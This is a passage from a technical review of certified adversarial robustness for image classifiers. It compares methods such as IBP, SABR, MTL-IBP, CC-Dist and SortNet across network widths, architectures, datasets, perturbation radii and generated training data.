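Mao and colleagues trained CNN7 with IBP at 0.5 to 16 times its usual width. As width increased, the certified share of training images kept rising, but by smaller amounts, and tightness slowly fell. They then measured test accuracy, using MN-BaB with a 1,000-second limit for certification. Width 1 is the standard CNN7, and accuracies are in percent.

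| Setting | Training | Width | Natural | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 1 → 4 | 98.83 → 98.86 | 98.10 → 98.23 |
| | SABR | 1 → 4 | 98.99 → 98.99 | 98.20 → 98.32 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 1 → 4 | 97.44 → 97.66 | 93.26 → 93.35 |
| | SABR | 1 → 4 | 98.82 → 98.48 | 93.38 → 93.85 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 1 → 2 | 67.93 → 68.06 | 55.85 → 56.18 |
| | IBP-R | 1 → 2 | 78.43 → 80.46 | 60.87 → 62.03 |
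| | SABR | 1 → 2 | 79.24 → 79.89 | 62.84 → 63.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 1 → 2 | 47.35 → 47.83 | 34.17 → 33.98 |
| | SABR | 1 → 2 | 50.78 → 51.56 | 34.12 → 34.95 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 0.5 → 1 → 2 | 24.47 → 25.33 → 25.40 | 18.76 → 19.46 → 19.92 |
| | SABR | 0.5 → 1 → 2 | 27.56 → 28.63 → 28.97 | 20.54 → 21.21 → 21.36 |

The widest network has higher certified accuracy than the standard one in ten of 11 comparisons, by 0.09 to 1.16 points. The exception is IBP at 8/255, where it is 0.19 points lower, although Mao and colleagues write that width improves certified accuracy in all settings. Many of the gains are no larger than the variation between random seeds. Still, if width made no difference, the wider network would do better in at least ten of 11 comparisons less than 1% of the time, so the effect is probably real.

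The ranking of the methods by certified accuracy is almost the same at both widths. SABR is ahead of IBP everywhere except on the standard CNN7 at 8/255, where the two are practically tied. At 2/255, it leads by about seven points at both widths. SABR also beats IBP-R in both certified and natural accuracy on the standard network, but on the wider one its lead in certified accuracy is smaller and its natural accuracy is lower than IBP-R's.

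Width matters far more when the network is small to begin with. Mao and colleagues also used IBP to train a fully connected network with six hidden layers on MNIST at 0.1:

| Neurons per layer | Natural | Certified | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85.70 | 67.71 | 0.871 |
| 200 | 88.42 | 73.77 | 0.857 |
| 400 | 90.31 | 79.89 | 0.803 |

Certified accuracy rises by 12 points here, compared with 0.13 points from making CNN7 four times as wide in the same setting. Presumably the small network lacks the capacity to meet the constraints of IBP training and still distinguish the digits.

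On CNN7, wider networks and new training methods both bring small gains. Doubling the width adds 1.16 points of certified accuracy to IBP-R at 2/255, while distillation adds an average of 0.92 points to CC-IBP. If a comparison gives one method a wider network, readers could therefore easily mistake the effect of width for an effect of training. De Palma's literature table mixes widths because it lists the best published result for each method, whatever the network. This puts the new method, CC-Dist, at a disadvantage, but on the standard CNN7 it still beats the double-width SABR network on both accuracies.

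### Other convolutional networks

Kaulen and colleagues repeated their Pareto search on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with four further architectures: a five-layer CNN5, a nine-layer CNN9, and versions of CNN7 with half and twice as many convolutional filters. For each training method they then merged the fronts of all the architectures. The wide CNN7 did very well across the whole trade-off, but other networks contributed too:

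- For SABR, the standard CNN7 makes up more than half of the merged front, mainly at the end with high certified accuracy.
- For MTL-IBP, the merged front includes three standard CNN7s and one CNN5.
- For CROWN-IBP, it includes one CNN5.
- For IBP, it includes one standard CNN7, with a trade-off much like that of the wide ones.

Kaulen and colleagues list no CNN9 among the networks that contribute to the fronts, which fits the finding that depth beyond seven layers does not help. They call the experiment preliminary because a limit of 300 seconds per image may favour small networks. The verifier could also hold only half as many subproblems in memory for the wide CNN7 and CNN9 as for CNN5. With more time, the wide network might contribute more to the fronts. The experiment compares architectures within each method, so it does not show whether the methods would rank the same way on CNN5 or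 CNN9.

The ranking of methods changes most clearly on a smaller network. SABR beats IBP-R on both natural and certified accuracy on CNN7, but on a four-layer convolutional network at 2/255, Mao and colleagues report 75.6% natural and 57.7% certified accuracy for SABR, and 78.2% and 62.0% for IBP-R. COLT, the older method that attacks hidden layers, also does better than SABR on the small network, with 78.4% and 60.7%.

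The comparison is not fair, because the figures for IBP-R and COLT come from earlier papers, while Mao and colleagues gave the verifier only 200 seconds per image on their SABR network. A longer limit might well narrow the gap in certified accuracy, but it could not affect natural accuracy, where SABR is almost three points behind. This may be because SABR constrains the network more, with a tightness of 0.182 compared with 0.033 for IBP-R, and a small network has less capacity to spare. SABR's settings may also have suited CNN7 better.

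The larger gap between mixed training and pure IBP training seems to carry over to other networks. SABR certifies 6.4 points more than IBP on the four-layer network and 7.0 points more on CNN7. MTL-IBP certifies 7.5 points more than IBP on CNN-B, the small network from Han and Kim's grafting experiments, and 8.4 points more on CNN7 in CTBENCH. These figures all come from plain convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but within that range the advantage does not depend on CNN7.

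### Residual networks and smooth activations

De Palma tested distillation on two networks that differ more from CNN7: PreActResNet18, an 18-layer residual network whose shortcut connections add a block's input to its output, and a CNN7 with tanh in place of ReLU. In each case, the teacher and student share an architecture. The tests again use CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and the certified figures come from linear bounds (CROWN) without splitting.

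| Network | Method | Natural | Certified by CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN7 with tanh | CC-IBP | 71.29 | 47.39 |
| | CC-Dist | 72.38 | 49.42 |
| PreActResNet18 | CC-IBP | 73.40 | 52.88 |
| | CC-Dist | 74.01 | 53.63 |

CC-Dist stays ahead of CC-IBP on both networks, but its gains on the residual network, 0.61 and 0.75 points, are hard to tell from noise. De Palma's confidence intervals for the ordinary CNN7 imply that the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.3 points for either accuracy. The gains are only about twice that. As in the main experiments, CC-Dist also had the advantage of a tuned teacher.

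In the table, CC-IBP reaches a natural accuracy of 79.83% on the ordinary CNN7 but only 73.40% on PreActResNet18, although the residual network is more accurate under adversarial training on TinyImageNet. This fits the result that interval bounds work less well in deeper networks. It could also mean that CC-IBP's settings, which earlier work chose for CNN7, need retuning for a residual network.

De Palma used CROWN because OVAL, the branch-and-bound verifier in the main experiments, supports neither network. For PreActResNet18, this is a limitation of the software. The network uses ReLUs, so neuron splitting can in principle decide every case. Ferrari and colleagues ran branch and bound on smaller residual networks with MN-BaB.

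Certified training needs no change for tanh, because tanh never decreases and IBP can still map the interval [l, u] to [tanh(l), tanh(u)]. For splitting, the obstacle is mathematical, because a tanh neuron has no linear cases and a verifier can only cut its input range into shorter pieces. On a piece of width w, tanh deviates from the straight line through its endpoints by at most about 0.1·w², so each halving divides this worst-case error by four but never removes it. As with input splitting, the procedure is therefore sure to finish only if the smallest margin is not zero, and the number of cases has no fixed limit like the 2ᵁ for a network with U unstable ReLUs.

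Training methods that make ReLUs stable or linear, such as IBP-R and linearity grafting, have no direct equivalent for tanh, which has no unstable state to penalise.

The effect of omitting branch and bound is unknown for these two networks. On the ordinary CNN7 at 2/255, the choice of verifier can change which training method looks best, so a ranking based on CROWN alone could be wrong.

None of these comparisons includes a vision transformer, whose attention layers multiply intermediate results by one another and so are not piecewise linear either.

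### Networks with a built-in limit on output change

All the networks so far can change their output much faster than their input, and the verifier has to work out by how much. ℓ∞-distance networks, which Bohang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, rule this out by construction. Each neuron computes the ℓ∞ distance between its input x and a trainable vector w:

u(x) = max_j |x_j − w_j| + b.

If each coordinate of x changes by at most ε, then each term |x_j − w_j| changes by at most ε, and so does their maximum. The next layer's inputs therefore change by at most ε, and the same argument applies to every later layer. Each class score changes by at most ε, whatever the depth, and each margin by at most 2ε. An input is certified if all its margins exceed 2ε, which takes one evaluation of the network to check.

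In a small example with two classes and two input coordinates, each class score is minus the ℓ∞ distance to a reference point, (0, 0) for class A and (1, 1) for class B. The input (0.2, 0.3) is at distance 0.3 from A and 0.8 from B, so the margin is 0.5 and the certificate holds for every ε below 0.25. No larger bound is possible here, because raising both coordinates by 0.25 makes the distances equal.

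A ReLU network can compute many of the same functions, but interval bound propagation (IBP) gives loose bounds on their outputs. For example, a ReLU network can compute the larger of two inputs as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If each input can vary by ε in either direction and x₂ is well above x₁, the output equals x₂ and also varies by ε. IBP adds a half-width of ε for x₁ to a half-width of 2ε for the ReLU, which gives 3ε. A neuron that takes the maximum directly avoids this error.

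An ℓ∞-distance neuron is difficult to train because, apart from ties, its gradient reaches only the input with the largest difference. SortNet, which Bohang Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses more of the input. Its neurons sort the absolute values |x_j + b_j| and take a weighted sum of the sorted list, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Neither the sorting nor the sum can amplify the largest change in any entry, so the guarantee is the same. Putting all the weight on the largest entry gives back the ℓ∞-distance neuron, up to the constant b.

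De Palma's literature table allows a comparison with ReLU networks. Each entry gives natural, then certified accuracy, in percent. The IBP result at 2/255 comes from the double-width CNN7.

| Setting | SortNet | IBP | CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.72 / 56.94 | 68.06 / 56.18 | 81.55 / 64.60 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 48.94 / 34.97 | 55.13 / 35.52 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.69 / 18.18 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
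| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 14.79 / 9.54 | 15.96 / 6.13 | 28.17 / 13.96 |

SortNet leads CC-Dist at 8/255 but is far behind it on both accuracies in the other three settings. At 2/255 it is about level with plain IBP training.

A likely reason is that branch and bound makes up for loose bounds at small radii but adds little at 8/255. At that radius, ReLU networks need tight interval bounds, which SortNet's neurons make unnecessary.

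The SortNet figures are published results, and neither retuning study included SortNet. But equal tuning seems unlikely to close the gap at 8/255. The retuned IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP networks in CTBENCH all certify between 35.2% and 35.5% of images at that radius, and the Pareto search of Kaulen and colleagues did not get noticeably higher. Changing the type of neuron makes a much bigger difference at this radius than changing the loss. De Palma describes Lipschitz-based methods, which include SortNet, as the unquestioned state of the art in this setting. De Palma also notes that training on additional generated images improves SortNet further. It is not known whether distillation would help SortNet too.

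### Combining a certified network with an accurate one

Müller, Balunović and Vechev proposed compositional architectures in 2021. These use a selection rule to send each input either to a certified network or to a more accurate one that is hard to verify, so no single network has to be both accurate and easy to certify.

An attacker who changes the input may also change which network the rule selects, so a certificate has to cover both the selection and the selected network's output. If a verifier proves that the rule picks the certified network for every input in the box, a proof for that network is enough. If the rule might pick either network, both need a proof, and the accurate network will rarely have one. The selection rule must therefore be easy to verify as well.

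Suppose the rule reliably sends 60% of images to the certified network, which classifies 95% of them correctly and certifies 80%. The accurate network gets the harder 40% and classifies 85% of those correctly. Natural accuracy is then 0.6 · 95 + 0.4 · 85 = 91%, and certified accuracy is 0.6 · 80 = 48%.

If the accurate network has no certificates of its own, the combination cannot certify more images than the certified network alone. It can be used to give up some certified accuracy for higher natural accuracy. Lowering the mixing weight α in MTL-IBP or the box ratio λ in SABR does the same within a single network, so a compositional architecture is worth using only where it achieves trade-offs beyond the Pareto fronts of those two methods.

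## How the gains carry over to other datasets and perturbation sizes

On CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP training at a perturbation radius of 2/255 is about as large on a small convolutional network as on CNN7, but it almost disappears at 8/255.

### Results in five settings

The table gives the retuned CNN7 results from CTBENCH, the benchmark by Mao and colleagues. Each entry shows natural accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent. The "Ordinary" column gives the natural accuracy of the same architecture after standard training.

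| Setting | Ordinary | IBP | CROWN-IBP | SABR | STAPS | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50 | 98.87 / 98.26 | 98.94 / 98.21 | 99.08 / 98.40 | 99.11 / 98.47 | 99.18 / 98.37 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 98.48 / 93.90 | 98.66 / 93.68 | 98.74 / 93.64 | 98.74 / 93.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 77.05 / 64.21 | 78.82 / 64.41 |
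| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 51.49 / 35.11 | 54.28 / 35.41 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 30.63 / 22.31 | 35.97 / 27.73 |

MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is 8.4 points higher than IBP's on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 7.9 points higher on TinyImageNet, but only about 0.1 points higher in the other three settings. Over three random seeds, the TinyImageNet lead averages 7.6 points, with standard deviations of about 0.2. The lead at 8/255 averages 0.24 points, which is no larger than the variation between seeds.

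At 8/255, MTL-IBP still leads by 5.8 points in natural accuracy, but much of this lead probably comes from the choice of settings. The differences in natural accuracy at this radius are much smaller in the Pareto search by Kaulen and colleagues. There, IBP and CROWN-IBP even have the highest certified accuracy among the networks with high natural accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP do better among those with lower natural accuracy.

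The small gains on MNIST have a different cause at each radius. At 0.1 there is almost nothing left to gain, since IBP already certifies 98.26% of images. At 0.3 the digits themselves probably help, because most of their pixels are nearly black (0) or nearly white (1). Two ReLUs in sequence can clean up such a pixel:

1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(2.5(x − 0.3))).

This function is 0 when x is at most 0.3 and 1 when x is at least 0.7. IBP computes both cases exactly, so an interval of half-width 0.3 around a black or white pixel shrinks to a single value. Colour photographs also contain every shade in between, and a network that removed small differences from them would also remove detail it needs.

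TinyImageNet differs from CIFAR-10 in resolution, number of classes and radius, so the table can't separate their effects. But among the colour images, the gains are large at 1/255 and 2/255 and vanish at 8/255, which suggests that the radius is responsible. CTBENCH has no setting that combines many classes with a large radius.

Even the order of the older methods changes from one benchmark to another. CROWN-IBP certifies 2.7 points less than IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but 2.3 points more on TinyImageNet. The Pareto search showed that SABR's weak result on TinyImageNet is mostly due to tuning.

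### Where accuracy is lost

The next table shows how accuracy falls, in percent, from ordinary training to certified robustness. The third column gives the better result of two adversarial training methods, PGD and the newer EDAC.

| Setting | Natural, ordinary training | Adversarial, adversarial training | Adversarial, MTL-IBP | Certified, MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50 | 98.97 | 98.44 | 98.37 |
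| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50 | 95.02 | 94.55 | 93.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27 | 72.42 | 67.69 | 64.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27 | 42.48 | 36.02 | 35.41 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96 | 33.16 | 28.49 | 27.73 |

A perfect verifier could add at most 3.3 points to the MTL-IBP network at 2/255 and 0.6 at 8/255 (last two columns), so any further improvement has to come from training. The possible gain from a perfect verifier exceeds one point for only four of the 30 CTBENCH networks with certified training, all at 2/255.

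A perfect verifier would also change which network is worth training, because training would no longer need to keep bounds tight. At 8/255, the EDAC network has a natural accuracy of 78.95% and withstands attacks on 42.48% of images. If the verifier could prove the network robust on all of those images, it would beat MTL-IBP by seven points in certified accuracy and almost 25 in natural accuracy. The PGD network would gain much less, since its adversarial accuracy is 35.93%, about the same as MTL-IBP's certified accuracy.

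At 8/255, the difficulty of proving robustness accounts for the smaller part of the lost accuracy. Even with adversarial training, which requires no proof, this architecture is open to attack on more than half of the test images.

### Possible reasons for the stall at 8/255

The MTL-IBP networks in CTBENCH have higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 than Gowal and colleagues' 2018 IBP networks, by 14.4 points at radius 2/255 but by only 3.4 at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled and recommend that research focus on them.

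At 8/255, the mixed methods may produce results similar to those of IBP training because they have to give up most of what distinguishes them from it. In CTBENCH, the best mixing weight α for MTL-IBP, which sets the weight on interval bounds, rises from 0.01 at 2/255 to 0.5 at 8/255, and the radius of SABR's small box rises from 0.3/255 to 5.6/255.

In *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024) trained MTL-IBP at a perturbation size of 8/255 with two values of the weight α. Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.05 raised natural accuracy from 53.69% to 64.58% but reduced certified accuracy from 35.08% to 28.71%. The figures for α = 0.05 are preliminary because they stopped verification after 24 hours and counted only the images finished by then.

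The amount of regularisation does not fully explain certified accuracy either. Mao and colleagues measured the tightness of each network's interval bounds and found that, at small radii, networks with lower tightness consistently had higher certified accuracy. At large radii the relation was unclear, and networks with similar tightness could differ considerably in certified accuracy.

Mao and colleagues also counted the neurons that are active on unperturbed images. On MNIST, TAPS and MTL-IBP keep more neurons active at radius 0.3 than at 0.1, while IBP does not. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training keeps more neurons active at the larger radius, but none of the certified methods does. They take this as a sign that certified training leaves capacity unused. The evidence is only a correlation, and on MNIST at 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP certify more images than IBP with fewer active neurons.

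A limit on what interval bounds can prove is a more likely explanation than a limit on what ReLU networks can compute at large radii, although the latter would fit SortNet's lead at 8/255. The EDAC network is a ReLU network, and attacks fail on 42.48% of its images. Some of those images may have adversarial examples that the attack missed, so the figure doesn't prove that a ReLU network can be robust on that many.

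The data could also limit certified accuracy. If two images with different labels differ by no more than 16/255 in every colour value, their boxes at radius 8/255 overlap, and no classifier can be robust at both. Altstidl and colleagues cite Zhang and Sun, who argue that unavoidable classification error of this kind, known as Bayes error, bounds certified accuracy. Such a bound would also apply to SortNet, so it can't explain why ReLU networks stop at around 35%.

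### Training on generated images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and adversarial training is known to improve with more. Altstidl and colleagues tested whether certified training does too. They added images from a diffusion model (a type of image generator) trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, so they used no outside photographs. In each epoch, 70% of the training images were generated and 30% were real, while the total number of images per epoch stayed the same.

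The main ℓ∞ experiments used SortNet and the older ℓ∞-distance network at a perturbation size of 8/255. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, is a common way to reduce overfitting. Each CIFAR-10 entry gives natural accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent, for the better of two training lengths.

| Dataset and network | Real images only | With generated images |
|---|---|---|
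| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-distance network | 57.34 / 34.25 | 62.02 / 37.53 |
| CIFAR-10, SortNet with dropout | 53.38 / 39.72 | 53.29 / 41.32 |
| CIFAR-10, SortNet without dropout | 56.09 / 37.44 | 54.75 / 41.78 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞-distance network | 25.99 / 9.36 | 27.73 / 10.47 |
| CIFAR-100, SortNet without dropout | 24.93 / 9.20 | 27.58 / 17.28 |

Certified accuracy rises in every row of the table. The generated images seem to work mainly by reducing overfitting. SortNet's natural accuracy was 12.89 points higher on the real training images than on the test images without dropout, and 4.16 points higher with it. The network without dropout, which overfitted more, also gained more from the generated images. The jump on CIFAR-100 is therefore hard to judge, because the table has no SortNet baseline with dropout for that dataset. On CIFAR-10, the gain without dropout shrinks from 4.3 points to 2.1 when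 measured against the better baseline.

The best result, 41.78%, is 1.39 points above SortNet's published figure. All of these results come from single runs, and Altstidl and colleagues say that a different seed or a small change in the settings can shift certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point. The evidence supports the direction of the effect well, but not its exact size.

Increasing the number of generated images beyond one million brought hardly any further gain. In earlier work on adversarial training, by contrast, going from one million to 100 million added about 2.5 points.

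For MTL-IBP, the generated images appeared to severely harm the results. The table shows results, in percent, for some of the runs with α = 0.5 at 8/255. The certified figures from 21.07 to 0.34 come from verification runs stopped after 24 hours. The third column gives the number of epochs divided by the size of the whole image pool, including the 50,000 real images.

| Epochs | Generated images | Epochs per 100,000 images | Natural | Certified |
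|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260 | none | 520 | 53.69 | 35.08 |
| 520 | 200,000 | 208 | 57.34 | 33.05 |
| 260 | 100,000 | 173 | 57.70 | 32.04 |
| 260 | 200,000 | 104 | 66.04 | 21.07 |
| 520 | 500,000 | 95 | 68.63 | 17.57 |
| 520 | 1,000,000 | 50 | 79.10 | 0.54 |
| 260 | 500,000 | 47 | 79.31 | 0.34 |
| 260 | 10,000,000 | 3 | 94.82 | 0.00 |

Altstidl and colleagues conclude that MTL-IBP cannot benefit from generated data, but their results may instead come from the way ε was scheduled. The training code may have stretched the gradual increase of ε to match the size of the image pool, while each epoch still covered only 50,000 images. With a large pool, training would then end before ε had risen much above zero. This would explain why doubling both the epochs and the generated images leaves the result almost unchanged, and why the accuracies follow the order of the third column.

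The last row fits this reading. Its natural accuracy of 95% is typical of an ordinarily trained network, and even adversarial training at this radius reaches only about 79%, so neither the attack nor the bounds can have had much influence on that network. Until someone repeats the experiment with a fixed schedule for ε, the result is weak evidence against using generated data with IBP-based methods.

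Generated images are now commonly added to the training data for Lipschitz networks, which have a built-in limit on how much their output can change. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) adds them too, but discards the 20% that a separate classifier rates least convincing. That classifier was pretrained on 940 million outside images, so the filtering brings in some outside information. *LipNeXt* (2026) leaves generated images out by default and reports results with them separately, so readers can distinguish the effect of the data from that of the network.

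### Images that no method certifies

Combining methods would be an easy way to improve if they failed on different images, so Mao and colleagues counted how many of their six networks certify each of the 10,000 test images. The last column is the number of images that all six would fail to certify if their failures were independent.

| Setting | All six certify | Some certify | None certifies | None, if independent |
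|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 9,743 | 164 | 93 | 0 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 9,180 | 368 | 452 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 4,311 | 3,339 | 2,350 | 35 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 2,268 | 2,526 | 5,206 | 766 |

The networks share far more failures than chance would produce, including across architectures. On MNIST at a perturbation size of 0.3, the MTL-IBP versions of CNN5 and CNN7 fail on 746 and 610 images respectively. They share 516 of these failures, compared with about 46 if the failures were independent.

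Any difference in difficulty between images produces more overlap than independence predicts, so that baseline is easy to exceed. Mao and colleagues suggest that each image has an intrinsic difficulty, and that training might improve if it moved from easy images to hard ones.

The middle column shows that the choice of method can affect at most 4% of images on MNIST. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it can affect a quarter of them, although five of the six methods have almost the same certified accuracy there. These methods evidently certify somewhat different images.

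At 8/255, 47.9% of images are certified by at least one of the six networks, well above the best result for a single network. A combined classifier would not necessarily reach 47.9%, because it would have to select the right network for each image. For example, ten networks that each always predict a different class would together certify every image, but their predictions would not help identify the correct class.

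On a new dataset, the share of hard images will therefore probably affect certified accuracy more than the choice among recent methods does. Testing a few methods on a sample of the new images would show how large the middle group is, and so whether a long search for the best method is worthwhile.

### Corrupted images

A certificate covers small changes of any kind, but in practice blur, noise or bad lighting can change many of an image's pixels by more than ε. Mao and colleagues tested their networks on MNIST-C, a version of MNIST with 15 kinds of corruption, and on CIFAR-10-C. None of the networks had trained on these corruptions.

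Certified training usually helped with local damage such as blur, noise and pixelation. Both certified and adversarial training did worse than ordinary training on global changes such as brightness and contrast. Brightening an image by a tenth of the full range shifts every colour value by about 25/255, three times the larger CIFAR-10 radius, so a certificate at that radius gives no protection.

Certified training did better than adversarial training on MNIST images reduced to their edges, but worse on images with an added stripe. Higher certified accuracy did not reliably mean better results on corrupted images, and the training radius made little difference for most corruptions.

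For these findings, Mao and colleagues divide accuracy on corrupted images by natural accuracy, so on CIFAR-10 a network with a better ratio can still make more mistakes. If corruption did not reduce the accuracy of the MTL-IBP network for 8/255, its ratio would be 1 but its accuracy only 54.28%. An ordinary network with a natural accuracy of 91.27% would match that accuracy with a ratio of 0.59. This hardly matters on MNIST, where all the natural accuracies are close to 99%.

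### Larger images, other norms and other data

Neither CTBENCH nor the Pareto study goes beyond TinyImageNet, and De Palma's distillation experiments stop at ImageNet64. Altstidl and colleagues left out ImageNet because deterministic guarantees on it were still low and only one of their four network types supported it. A standard ImageNet classifier takes 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or about 150,000 input values, which is 49 times as many as for CIFAR-10.

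Randomized smoothing has much stronger results on ImageNet, though its guarantees are only probabilistic. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) raised certified accuracy there from 36% to 53% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5. An attacker who spread that change evenly over 150,000 values could move each by only about 1/255. An ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 allows every value to change by that much, in any combination of directions. But the ℓ2 attacker may also concentrate the whole change on a few pixels, so neither guarantee implies the other.

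Interval bounds suit the ℓ∞ norm because the allowed region is a box. An ℓ2 ball is round, and the smallest box around a ball of radius 36/255, a common test size, allows every value to change by 36/255 at once. That is 4.5 times the radius at which IBP training already works poorly. For a first-layer neuron with weights w and a ball of radius r, a verifier can compute the exact half-width of the interval, r‖w‖₂, but it loses the round shape once it stores the results as separate intervals.

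Lipschitz networks provide scalable deterministic certificates for the ℓ2 norm, so Mao and colleagues go too far in saying that no scalable deterministic certified training exists for norms other than ℓ∞, although this is true of bound propagation. Lipschitz networks keep the largest singular value of every weight matrix at or below 1, so that no layer can increase the ℓ2 distance between two inputs. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives a certificate for such networks, under which the prediction cannot change within an ℓ2 radius equal to the smallest margin divided by √2. A margin of 0.3 therefore certifies a radius of 0.21, or about 54/255.

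Altstidl and colleagues trained LOT, a network of this type, with generated images and certified 69.05% of CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. LOT's best result without generated images was 64.53%. The extra data therefore helps in both norms, at least for networks that limit output change by design.

Randomized smoothing is much weaker when the attacker is bounded in the ℓ∞ norm, so a method's rank in one norm does not necessarily carry over to another. Mao and colleagues compared their networks with published results for adaptive randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10. The best certified accuracy for adaptive smoothing was 51.98% at a perturbation size of 2/255 and 14.57% at 8/255, compared with 64.41% and 35.41% for MTL-IBP.

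Other attacks do not fit a small box. In a patch attack, the attacker may change a few neighbouring pixels by any amount but cannot change the rest. CTBENCH does not cover patch attacks.

Kaulen and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to other kinds of data either. Word substitutions in text are discrete, so someone must first decide which ones a certificate should cover. In a table of patient records, age and blood pressure have different units, so a single ε for both means little until someone chooses a scale for each. Rescaling also changes the effective radius, and on CIFAR-10 a change in radius was enough to eliminate an eight-point lead.
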